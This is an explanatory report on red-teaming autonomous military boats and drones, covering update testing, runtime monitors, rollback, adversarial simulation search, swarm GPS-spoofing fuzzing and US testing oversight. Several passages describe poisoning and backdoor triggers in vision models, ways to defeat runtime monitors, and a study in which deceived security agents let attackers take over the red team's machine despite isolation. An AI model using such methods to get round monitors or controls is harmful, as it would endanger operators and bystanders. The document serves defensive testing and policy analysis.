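In June 2026 the White House ordered a revision of the directive by 3 September. The revision was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and no revised text appears to have been public by early December. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Tests after weapon updates could be among the first to be cut back, because the weapon is already in service and the troops using it want the new version.

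### A new vision model for the patrol boat

Suppose the unarmed patrol boat is due to get a new vision model, which the contractor has trained on another year of pictures. The red team has two weeks, which is not enough time to repeat every earlier attack. It begins with a change analysis, listing everything that differs between the two versions and tracing each difference to whatever depends on it.

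| What differs | What depends on it | What the red team attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The training pictures | Everything the model has learned | The sources and labels of the new pictures; the model, by searching for backdoor triggers |
| Confidence scores, which now run lower | The planner's threshold for raising an alert | The threshold, using craft that score just below it |
| A new label, "jet ski" | Planner rules that engineers wrote for the old labels | Those rules, using raiders on jet skis |
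| Time per picture, up from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds | A rule that ten matching pictures in a row confirm a raider | The rule, using craft that pass behind buoys to break up the sequence |
| The update file | The check of the maker's signature | The check, using an altered file |

If nobody has written a rule for the new label, the planner may ignore jet skis, as the safety module on the Royal Navy's Bauza apparently ignored vessels with the poisoned label. The slower model also delays every alert, because ten pictures now take four seconds instead of one second. In the extra three seconds, a raider travelling at 40 knots gets about 60 metres closer. Tests of the model alone would probably miss both problems, because they arise in the planner.

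The red team can skip most of the engine controller if engineers have kept its code separate from the vision software, but it should check that the separation holds under attack. The Department of Defense recommends this practice, called code isolation, partly because changes to noncritical software then need only limited testing. The vision model can still send false labels to the planner by the normal route, so engineers should not class it as noncritical just because its code is separate.

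Meanwhile, the boat's engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. Suppose the old model got 1,900 of 2,000 recorded scenes right and the new one gets 1,940, raising accuracy from 95% to 97%. The new model corrects 75 of the old one's 100 mistakes but makes 35 mistakes in scenes that the old one got right. If 20 of those scenes show low craft against the lights of the harbour, raiders have a new weakness to exploit, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Engineers should compare the versions scene by scene and give the red team the list of new mistakes.

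The regression tests should include every attack that worked in the past, because a repair made for the old model may not protect the new one. But the tests can't cover a hull pattern that nobody has recorded, and a craft in a recording keeps to its course whatever the boat does. A real raider who sees the boat turn towards a decoy will head for the gap this leaves. The red team therefore needs some time on the water with the new model, using people who can change their plan when the boat responds.

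### Opposing forces that jam, deceive and imitate enemy machines

In training, a red team has an ordinary crew working with the boat for days at a time, which it seldom has during development. A later Defense Science Board task force considered this in a study of counter autonomy, or ways to defeat an enemy's autonomous systems. The task force found that the US government concentrated on fielding its own autonomous systems and, apart from many programmes against drones, paid very little attention to countering those of its enemies (Armistead, 2020, *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*).

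The task force recommended a strong opposing force that mimics enemy autonomy, and red teams that work across land, sea, air and other domains. It also wanted guidance on how to test American systems, during development, fielding and sustainment, against an enemy's counter-autonomy methods. Armistead's summary gives no exercise results to support these recommendations.

An opposing force that steers its boats by hand cannot easily imitate an autonomous enemy. Twenty autonomous boats could approach from twenty directions at once, repeat a failed approach all night and keep attacking despite losses that no human crew would accept. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest. To imitate an autonomous enemy well, the opposing force needs software from people who did not build the navy's boats. Otherwise both sides' boats may behave alike,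 and the crew will learn to beat boats like its own instead of the enemy's.

The Department of Defense recommends combining live equipment with simulation. For example, the opposing force could feed false positions straight into a boat's navigation software instead of transmitting false satellite signals that might affect other ships. The crew would get realistic practice, but the exercise would not test whether the boat's receiver could reject a false signal.

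The opposing force could also cut the satellite link to every boat at once, as in the Starlink outage of August 2025. The exercise would show whether the crew notices that the positions on its screen are out of date and whether anyone sends a crewed launch to cover the harbour approach.

Crews have to learn which signs justify distrusting the machine. For example, a boat's reported position may drift slowly away from its position on shore radar, or several boats may lose contact in the order a passing jammer would reach them. After each exercise, the opposing force should explain what it did and when. Otherwise, a crew that missed a deception might conclude that all had gone well.

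Too much distrust is also costly. Suppose the opposing force deceives the boat on 25 of 100 training patrols. The crew takes over on 20 of those 25, but also on 15 of the 75 patrols with no deception. It was therefore right in 20 of 35 takeovers, or 57%. If real deception happens on only one patrol in a hundred, a crew that reacts to the same signs will be right about 4% of the time:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04

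A crew with that record will probably stop taking over. It would do better to start with a quick check, such as comparing the boat's position with the radar, and take over only if the two disagree. Exercises should also include long stretches in which nothing happens, because most of the crew's real patrols will be uneventful.

In some cases the crew will not have time for any check. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were discussing AI that identifies and recommends targets, but an exercise can measure the same problem on a patrol boat. If the supervisor has 20 seconds to stop a pursuit and checking the radar takes 45, more training will not help much. Engineers will have to give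 the supervisor more time or make the boat do the check itself.

For weapons, the Department of Defense's directive requires the services to certify that operators have had suitable training and to review periodically whether operators and commanders understand the system's limitations, including those that enemy action may cause. CSIS would go further by using autonomous systems in exercises now and systematically analyzing each mission afterward, so that tactics develop along with the technology. Both the crew and the engineers need the results, since a mistake that several crews make may come from a fault in the display.

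### Monitors, rollback and limits on use

The navy cannot repair a weakness it does not know about, but it can limit the harm with a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a system in operation and intervenes if the system exceeds set limits. On the patrol boat, a short program could check the boat's speed, position and distance from other vessels, and stop the boat if any of them crossed a limit. It would stop a boat that got too close to a ferry whether the cause was poisoned data, a forged order or an ordinary fault, so it would not have to recognise an attack.

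Engineers can work out the smallest safe distance from the boat's speed v, the delay t before it starts to slow down, and its deceleration a:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the boat needs 120 metres to stop. A red team might try to delay the radar data by another 3 seconds. The boat would then need 150 metres, and a monitor with its limit at 120 metres would act 30 metres too late. One fix is to make the monitor slow the boat whenever the radar data is old.

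The team should also find out whether the monitor uses the same camera as the vision model, because one false picture could defeat both if they share it. It should try to set off the monitor, as it would any protective function, for example by sending small craft across the boat's path 110 metres ahead.

Other protective functions can interfere with the monitor. The Department of Defense advises programmes to define clearly which decisions belong to the autonomous software, the runtime protection and the fault-handling component. A red team can test those boundaries by causing two problems at once. If a jammed link triggers the boat's return home while a nearby vessel triggers a stop, engineers should already know which response takes priority.

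A monitor can enforce only the limits someone has written. A boat that fails to detect a raiding craft may still stay within every limit on speed, position and distance, so the navy may need to undo the update that caused the weakness.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software. It works best if the navy sends each update to one or two boats first, so that most of the fleet still has the old version when a problem appears. For weapons, the Department of Defense's directive requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. A team could test rollback on the patrol boat by jamming the link halfway through and seeing whether the boat ends up with an old vision model and a new planner that do not work together.

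Rollback can also bring back weaknesses that the update had fixed. An enemy who knows of an old flaw might send the boat an earlier version with the maker's genuine signature. The boat should therefore refuse any old version that the navy has not specifically approved for rollback, and the red team should try to install one that the navy has withdrawn. If the boat learns from its logs, restoring the program will not remove false lessons, so engineers may have to restore earlier data too.

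Limits on use are often the quickest protection, because they may need no new code. After researchers publish an attack on a similar vision model, the navy could tell supervisors to check every radar contact that the camera does not confirm. If each of ten boats has six such contacts in a ten-hour night, one supervisor has to check six an hour. An enemy who learned of the rule could set fifty cheap radar reflectors adrift and hide the real raid among them.

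Crews may also stop following a limit that exists only as an order, especially when it makes their work harder. A red team can test for this by giving the crew a busy night in an exercise, then counting how many of the unconfirmed contacts anyone looked at.

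## Searching for weaknesses by computer and estimating how many remain

A red team on the water might stage a few dozen encounters in a week. A simulator can run thousands overnight, and an automatic search can use the result of each one to choose the next. The search may find rare combinations of speed, weather and timing that nobody on the team would think to try. It will also miss some weaknesses, and estimates of how many tend to be too low.

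### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification is a search for a case in which a system breaks a stated requirement. Suppose the patrol boat must always stay at least 50 metres from other vessels. A plain pass or fail gives a search program little to work with, because nearly every simulated encounter is a pass. Engineers therefore turn the requirement into a score:

score = min over time of (distance − 50)

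If the boat's closest approach to a ferry is 80 metres, the score is +30. If it is 46 metres, the score is −4 and the boat has broken the requirement. A program called an optimiser then varies the ferry's starting point, speed and course to lower the score. If the score is +30 when the ferry travels at 8 knots and +15 at 10 knots, both runs pass, but the drop is a reason to try 12 knots next.

Timing requirements can be scored the same way. If the boat must report every craft within ten seconds of sighting it, the score can be ten minus the longest delay in seconds. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language in which engineers can write such requirements and compute a score for each run. The score is positive when the run meets the requirements and negative when it does not.

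A good score can be meaningless, since a boat that never sights another craft will have no late reports. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which uses falsification both to train and to test a vessel's planner, separately counts the encounters in which a traffic rule applied.

The score can also be uncertain. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 5 metres, a closest approach of 53 metres gives a score between −2 and +8. *pacSTL* (2025) computes a range of this kind for two vessels meeting head-on, because nobody can predict exactly where the other vessel will go. Someone then has to decide whether a range that includes zero counts as a failure.

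A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. An optimiser can get stuck on a mildly bad encounter when a much worse one exists elsewhere, so engineers usually start it from many different points. They also can't assume that a boat that handles the hardest encounter will handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this assumption, common in testing other real-time systems, generally fails for self-driving software. The patrol boat might turn away sharply from a fast craft at 100 metres but react late to a slow one at 200.

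### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search that can choose any conditions often returns absurd failures, such as three ferries ramming the boat at once. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure. At each step t, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a change of course by another vessel, given the current situation sₜ. It tries to maximise

Σ log Pr(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

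Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the boat hits a ferry if the ferry makes either one violent turn, with probability 0.001, or three ordinary turns, each with probability 0.2. The second path has probability 0.2³, or 0.008, which is higher than 0.001, so the search should favor that path. A learning program usually runs the search. It loses points for each unlikely step and, if the run ends safely, for how far it was from causing a failure.

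Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this approach on a simulated ship with automatic collision avoidance. The program steered two hostile ships and could give each one up to five new waypoints along its route. Much like an outside tester, it had access to only part of the simulator's internal state. The researchers trained it from scratch five times on 100 traffic cases, and each run took about five days on 64 processor cores. On average, the hostile ships caused a collision in 66.8% of the cases. An earlier version with one hostile ship had produced only near misses.

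That figure applies to ships that were trying to collide, not to ordinary traffic. The researchers also measured success on the same 100 cases they had used for training, so it is unclear how well the program would do in unfamiliar traffic. In some cases no collision was possible, because the hostile ships started too far away or were too slow. In another case, two of the three learning methods failed, but the third found a collision by cutting across at a wide angle and then turning sharply. It is therefore worth running several kinds of search on the same boat.

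When the researchers made the target ship dodge to port instead of starboard, the share of cases in which one trained program caused a collision fell from 68% to 19%. An owner who repeated only the old test might have concluded that the change made the ship much safer. After more training against both versions of the ship, the program caused collisions in 55% of cases. The attacks on the Go program KataGo followed a similar pattern, so an automated attacker needs retraining whenever its target changes.

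In their adaptive stress testing, Sitorus and colleagues treated small course changes as more likely than large ones and made every new waypoint bring a ship closer to its destination. This keeps the routes realistic for merchant ships, but a raider may well double back. When a red team uses the method, the probabilities should reflect what an enemy could easily do, even if ordinary sailors almost never do it.

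### Fuzzing drones and swarms

Harguess and Ward define fuzzing as giving a program invalid, unexpected or random data. A simple fuzzer sends a program thousands of altered messages and records which ones crash it. Many fuzzers also keep any message that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further.

A drone can fly into a hill while all its software is running normally, so a fuzzer for drones also needs a physical measure of failure. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) uses the distance to a collision, which makes its fuzzing a form of falsification.

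In the swarms studied, each drone tries to reach a destination, avoid collisions and stay in formation. If false satellite signals make one drone drift sideways, a neighbour may follow to keep the formation and hit an obstacle. Because the drone that crashes is not the one that received the false signals, investigators may examine the wrong drone. A shift of 5 to 10 metres can be enough to cause a crash, and many defences designed for single drones ignore errors of that size.

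The first fuzzer estimated which drones had the most influence on their neighbours, then adjusted the timing of the false signals to bring a neighbour closer to an obstacle. It succeeded 48.8% of the time on average against one well-known swarm algorithm and never against a second. The researchers then built another fuzzer, which looks for a case where a short deception sends the neighbour round one side of the obstacle and a long one sends it round the other. It repeatedly halves the range between the two durations until it finds a collision. It succeeded 60.2% and 86.5% of the time against the two algorithms.

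A developer with only the first tool could have mistaken the second algorithm for a safe one. But the success rates come from simulations in which the attacker is assumed to know the swarm's route, its control algorithm and the obstacle's location.

### AI agents that propose their own tests

Earlier fuzzers for drone software needed experts to specify the correct behaviour or a fixed fault pattern to look for. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, gave much of that work to AI agents. They examined PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots that many drones use. One agent reads the code and suggests a possible flaw, another writes a test and runs it in a simulator, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted misbehaviour.

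| Stage | Suggested flaws left |
|---|---|
| The first agent makes suggestions | 428 |
| The system removes those that need special hardware to test | 193 |
| The log-reading agent rejects those that did not appear in the simulator | 147 |
| Two experts reject false alarms | 107 |
| The researchers merge duplicates | 105 |

None of the 105 flaws was previously known. In one, PX4 accepts a new no-fly zone during a flight but does not reliably recheck its current route, so the drone can fly into the zone. In another, the drone reports that it has paused but continues towards its next waypoint. In a third, a drone that strays into a no-fly zone backs out, but if there is another zone behind it, it can shuttle between the two until someone takes over.

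The agents depended on careful preparation. In a small trial, GPT-5.4 found a known flaw in all three attempts when given only the relevant pieces of code, but none of the four models tested found it in the full source files. In a separate test, the log-reading agent missed 6 of 25 genuine failures, so some of the suggestions it rejected were probably real flaws.

These are flaws rather than demonstrated attacks. Many appear only after the drone's operator sends a particular command, so an enemy would need access to the command link or a way to provoke that command. For example, an enemy might put an obstacle in the drone's path so that the operator orders a pause. Red teams still have to work out such possibilities.

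Other agents break into computer networks, which could include a boat's control station. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older AI system, which needed a person to carry out its steps, with an autonomous one. Every autonomous run in the main comparison succeeded, but the sample was small and the targets were built for practice. Some runs stalled on a longer target outside the comparison.

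These tools can themselves be attacked. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents for offensive security. They acted as someone who controls the computer an agent is attacking and uses it to deceive the agent. With 10 of the agents, they could then take over the red team's own machine, in most cases even though the agent was supposed to be running in an isolated environment.

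That machine may hold the boat's source code and a list of unrepaired weaknesses. If an enemy has already infected the control station, sending an agent to test it could expose both to the enemy. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if the agent will act maliciously. The red team could run the agent on a computer that holds no secrets and can reach only the agreed targets. This also limits the damage if the agent makes a serious mistake on its own.

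### What the score and the simulator leave out

A search for violations of the 50-metre rule cannot catch a boat that keeps its distance from everyone while raiders enter the harbour, because that boat scores very well on the rule. Engineers can add a requirement that the approach never goes unwatched for more than ten minutes, scored as ten minus the longest gap in minutes. The search might then find that jamming the radio link sends the boat home too early. But somebody first has to realise that an unwatched approach is dangerous. The unsafe actions that analysts list with STPA, the method that works backwards from harms, are a good source of such requirements.

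This limit is weaker for agents that come up with possible flaws themselves, because they can infer what a command is supposed to do from the code or from published rules for drone messages. But some of the false alarms that the experts rejected came from agents misunderstanding what a command was supposed to do. An agent also can't learn from the autopilot's code that the navy cares more about the harbour approach than about finishing a patrol on time. If no requirement, document or prompt mentions a harm, a person will probably have to think of it.

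The simulator also limits what the search can find. More than half of the agents' 428 suggestions needed equipment, such as cameras or grippers, whose physical effects the simulator could not reproduce. A simulator can also model inaccurately what it does include, and an optimiser makes this worse by concentrating on whatever produces low scores. If the simulated radar wrongly loses any vessel behind a wave, the search may return hundreds of collisions that could never happen at sea.

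The usual remedy is to repeat some results on real equipment. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes physical tests of four of nine predicted fault scenarios in computer hardware that runs AI. Each scenario could be judged confirmed, disproved or inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict is useful because a failed reproduction may only mean that the test conditions were unsuitable, for example that the sea was too calm that day.

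A scale model is a cheaper intermediate step for boats. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a simulator paired with a tank, where researchers checked an automatic docking system on a model vessel. Tank tests can reveal problems caused by delays and sensor errors that the simulator lacks, but probably not those caused by the glare and traffic of a real harbour.

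Repeating only the simulated failures at sea can make the simulator seem more accurate than it is. If 12 out of 20 recur, the red team knows roughly how often the simulator's predicted failures are real, but not how many real failures it misses. To estimate that, the team also has to sail some encounters that the simulator rated safe.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Suppose two teams attack the same version of the patrol boat independently. The first finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, with six in common. The first team therefore found six of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses on the boat, its 20 are 40% of the total, which must be 50:

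20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6, or 29, different weaknesses, so about 21 remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many turn up in the next catch. Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. One more shared weakness would lower it to 43, and one fewer would raise it to 60. A standard correction for small samples gives 47:

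(20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 47

The usual 95% range around that figure is about 27 to 67. The teams have already found 29, so between 0 and 38 could remain.

The lists also have to be accurate. One team may report that jamming sends the boat home, while the other reports that the planner misreads radio silence. If these are the same weakness and nobody notices, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. False alarms also raise the estimate. If three of the second team's findings are wrong and the first team reported none of them, removing them lowers the estimate from 50 to 40.

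Even accurate lists can lead to a badly wrong estimate. The table shows three ways this could happen, using average results for the case with easy and hard weaknesses.

| Situation | First team | Second team | In common | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method's assumptions hold | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Both teams examine only the software and radio, which contain half the weaknesses | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
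| 10 weaknesses are easy to find and 90 are hard | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 24 | 100 |
| Engineers repair half of the first team's findings before the second team starts | 20 | 12 | 3 | 80 | 50 |

If the two teams think alike and neither examines the sensors, the sensor weaknesses have no effect on the overlap between their findings. The results are identical to those for a boat with half as many weaknesses, so the navy could not tell from the numbers that the teams had missed the sensors.

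Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, demonstrated this kind of error on a different problem, estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. The true number was known and ranged from 316 to 353 per run. When the estimate used two logs that lost data in the same outages, its 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. When Theodoro added a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed, the range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of faults in the experiment, but even if all of them counted as failures, the range would have contained the true number about 90% of the time.

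The navy could similarly pair software specialists with sailors who know how to hide a small craft. Both teams would still need to examine the whole boat, because if each stayed within its own speciality and they had only two findings in common, the estimate would rise to 150.

**Weaknesses that differ in difficulty.** In the table's third case, each team finds 80% of the easy weaknesses and 5% of the hard ones. Most of the weaknesses found by more than one team are easy, so the search looks far more complete than it is, even though the teams work independently.

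Automated reviewers also find some problems much more reliably than others. Snyk (2026), which sells a code scanner, ran the AI model Claude five times on the same code with the same instructions. Claude reported 161 problems that were not on the scanner's list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 161 may be false alarms, so the result is weak evidence about real weaknesses. Five runs of one model are also a poor substitute for five teams, because the runs are likely to share blind spots.

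Research on software inspections supports the same conclusion. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam's *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* reports that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions and that the estimates come out too low. It proposes correcting them with a factor based on past experience, which the builders of a new kind of boat won't have. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues' *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommend a version of the method that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two red teams are therefore too few for a reliable estimate. Because the most common errors lower the estimate,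 a high estimate is stronger evidence for continuing the search than a low estimate is for stopping it.

If engineers repair a weakness after the first search, the second team cannot find it again. This reduces the overlap between the two lists and raises the estimate, as in the last row of the table. The navy could delay repairs until both teams have finished, but that may be unsafe if the boat is in service. It could instead repair the most serious weaknesses at once and leave them out of both lists, but the estimate would then cover only the less serious ones.

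An update can also add weaknesses that neither team had a chance to find, so for a boat with monthly updates, last year's estimate is mostly out of date. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that the estimate applies to code that stays the same and may be of little use if developers are changing it quickly.

A single automated search can produce an estimate without a second team, by counting the kinds of failure it found only once. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this approach, which also comes from ecology. Suppose 10,000 random simulated encounters reveal 40 kinds of failure, 12 of which appeared once and six twice. The chance that the next encounter reveals a new kind is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. A common formula estimates the number of kinds still unseen by squaring the number that appeared once and dividing by double the number that appeared twice, which here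 gives 12² / (2 × 6) = 12.

These figures assume that every encounter is a random draw from the same set of conditions. A search that learns from its results breaks that assumption. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work showing that earlier methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk in fuzzing guided by code coverage. An enemy also breaks the assumption by choosing which situations the boat meets.

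## How much red teaming is enough, and who decides

Before sending out an autonomous patrol boat, someone has to decide that the remaining risk is worth taking, because neither a clean red-team report nor an estimate of undiscovered weaknesses can prove that the boat is safe.

One way to find that point is to compare the cost of another assessment with what it might save. Let p be the probability that the boat still has a serious flaw, d the probability that another red team would find it, L the average loss that finding it would prevent, and C the cost of the assessment, including any harm from the delay. Another assessment is worthwhile if

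p × d × L > C

If an earlier clean report has lowered p to 17%, d is 50% and L is $20 million, the navy should be willing to pay up to $1.7 million. Nobody will know these numbers well, but estimating them helps show where people disagree. An official who believes that testing is delaying a life-saving machine is assuming a high C, while one who expects a capable enemy to find the flaw is assuming a high L.

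How much red teaming is enough also depends on what the system is for. Delaying the boat for more red teaming does more harm if it would replace sailors in dangerous waters than if it would only assist a crewed launch.

### Who accepts the risk in the United States

Several American officials each accept part of the risk of an autonomous system.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
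| Begin formal development of an autonomous weapon | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design, a legal review and plans for testing |
| Field that weapon | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Test results, training and a further legal review |
| Accept a known safety hazard | The programme manager, or a more senior acquisition official if the hazard is worse | Hazard analysis |
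| Let the system operate on military networks | A designated authorising official | Security assessments and a plan for repairs |
| Put a major weapon into full production | The official in charge of the purchase | Operational tests and the test director's report |
| Use the system on a mission | The commander | Training, known limits and the situation |

The first two decisions come from Directive 3000.09, so an unarmed patrol boat would not go through them. The other decisions are separate, so officials can miss a weakness that involves more than one of them. One official might accept the risk that an enemy jams the boat's radio link, and another might accept the risk that the boat goes home when it loses the link. Both might overlook the possibility that an enemy jams the link to make the boat leave the harbour approach.

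The test director heads the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. For autonomous weapons on the office's oversight list, the director judges whether testing was rigorous and realistic enough. The directive, quoted in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), includes "potential adversary action" in realistic testing. The director cannot veto a weapon, but reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

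Whoever accepts the risk needs more than a pass or fail result. A useful record would list the unrepaired weaknesses, the parts the red team could not reach, and the limits on use that make the risk tolerable. It should also have an end date. American network authorisations have traditionally lasted up to three years, a long time for a boat that gets new software every month.

### Assessment before fielding, and the office that lost most of its staff

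The last two directors of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, argued in War on the Rocks (2025), a defence website, that the Pentagon should reinvest in testing so that weapons are ready before combat. Supporters of this position point out that failures can kill and that an enemy will look for them. They want a judge independent of the programme, which is why Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

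The evidence suggests that assessment before fielding can find weaknesses that testers know how to look for. Assessors found serious flaws at that stage in the weapons that GAO reviewed in 2018 and in the XQ-58A drone. There is much less support for the idea that assessment can be complete. The National Academies concluded that testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor in a learned model. They recommended making such attacks hard to plant and, where an attack would degrade the system's performance, adding a monitor to catch it. Testers would then stage a backdoor attack to check that the monitor detects it.

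On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found that redundant work and work not required by law were getting in the way of rapid deployment. Hegseth gave the office seven days to end its contractor support and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

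Reports differ on the size of the Pentagon testing office's earlier staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery in staffing. The table gives all authorised civilian posts, then those in five of the office's units.

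| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after years of ranging between 237 and 266. That is still almost four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, up from about two before the order. Some programmes came off the list because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains, but the office removed others because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

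For red teaming of autonomous systems, where the office's losses fell matters more than their total. The cyber unit has nearly recovered, but the office closed the unit that handled emerging technologies, and its staff told the auditors that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A team drawn from the remaining staff may be better at finding a factory-set password than at judging whether a boat can cope with false satellite signals.

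GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. It identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it found no confirmed cases. The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because a smaller staff will find fewer of them.

Critics in Congress objected from the start, with Senator Jack Reed calling the order "reckless and damaging". In an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained that the Pentagon had still produced no analysis to justify the order and that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The Pentagon maintains that the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons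 testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Without the DOT&E reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell who is right.

### Speed as protection

Hegseth argues that slowness is the greater danger. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. His January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of public release, and for updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. It names testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. That could include much of the department's own guidance on red teaming, which the strategy's published text never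 mentions.

The war in Ukraine supports this position. Jamming stopped many drones until units added new guidance software, and more people would have died if they had spent a year perfecting it. Results in the Pentagon's drone competitions also improved quickly. In the first, early in 2026, only 24% of drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models that military operators tried at long distance reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

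The department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of that second round, and more than 200,000 across the programme by 2027. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, or about 81 per model. Even if a model flew 81 sorties without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 4%, and distance flown doesn't show how a drone behaves when someone is trying to deceive it. A failure rate that high may be acceptable for a cheap attack drone, but a weakness that every copy shares is more serious because an enemy who finds it could stop them all.

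Whether fast updates close weaknesses depends on what else they do. Over the long run, the average number of weaknesses in a system is

N = r × T

where r is the number of new weaknesses that arrive each month and T is the average number of months each one lasts. T includes the time to find a weakness as well as the time to repair it. Suppose a patrol boat with slow updates gains one weakness every two months, and each takes eight months to find and four to repair.

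| | New weaknesses per month | Months to find | Months to repair | Average number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow updates | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Fast updates | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Fast updates and a standing red team | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In this example, fast updates alone make the boat less safe, because they add weaknesses faster than anyone finds them. With a red team that finds them in three months, the fast boat is the safest of the three. The numbers are invented. If fast updates added no more weaknesses than slow ones, speed alone would help (0.5 × 9 = 4.5). The Pentagon could measure r and T for its own systems, but the strategy instead requires measures of deployment speed, use and effect on the mission.

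The complaint about delay is fair, but testing may not be the main cause. The average major weapon now takes more than 12 years to deliver, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that auditors blame immature technology and staff shortages for slowing the fast-track programmes. An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found that testing in repeated rounds, as leading companies do, could speed up delivery. Cutting testers would then save little time, and might add delays if engineers discover a flaw only after building a thousand drones with it.

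### Early fielding with limits

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, wants the military to "field to learn", but he would never use an advanced autonomous system for the first time in combat. Units would first try it in exercises and experiments, within a defined operating envelope, and commanders would know whether they could recall it. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan also argues that independent red teaming must become standard practice.

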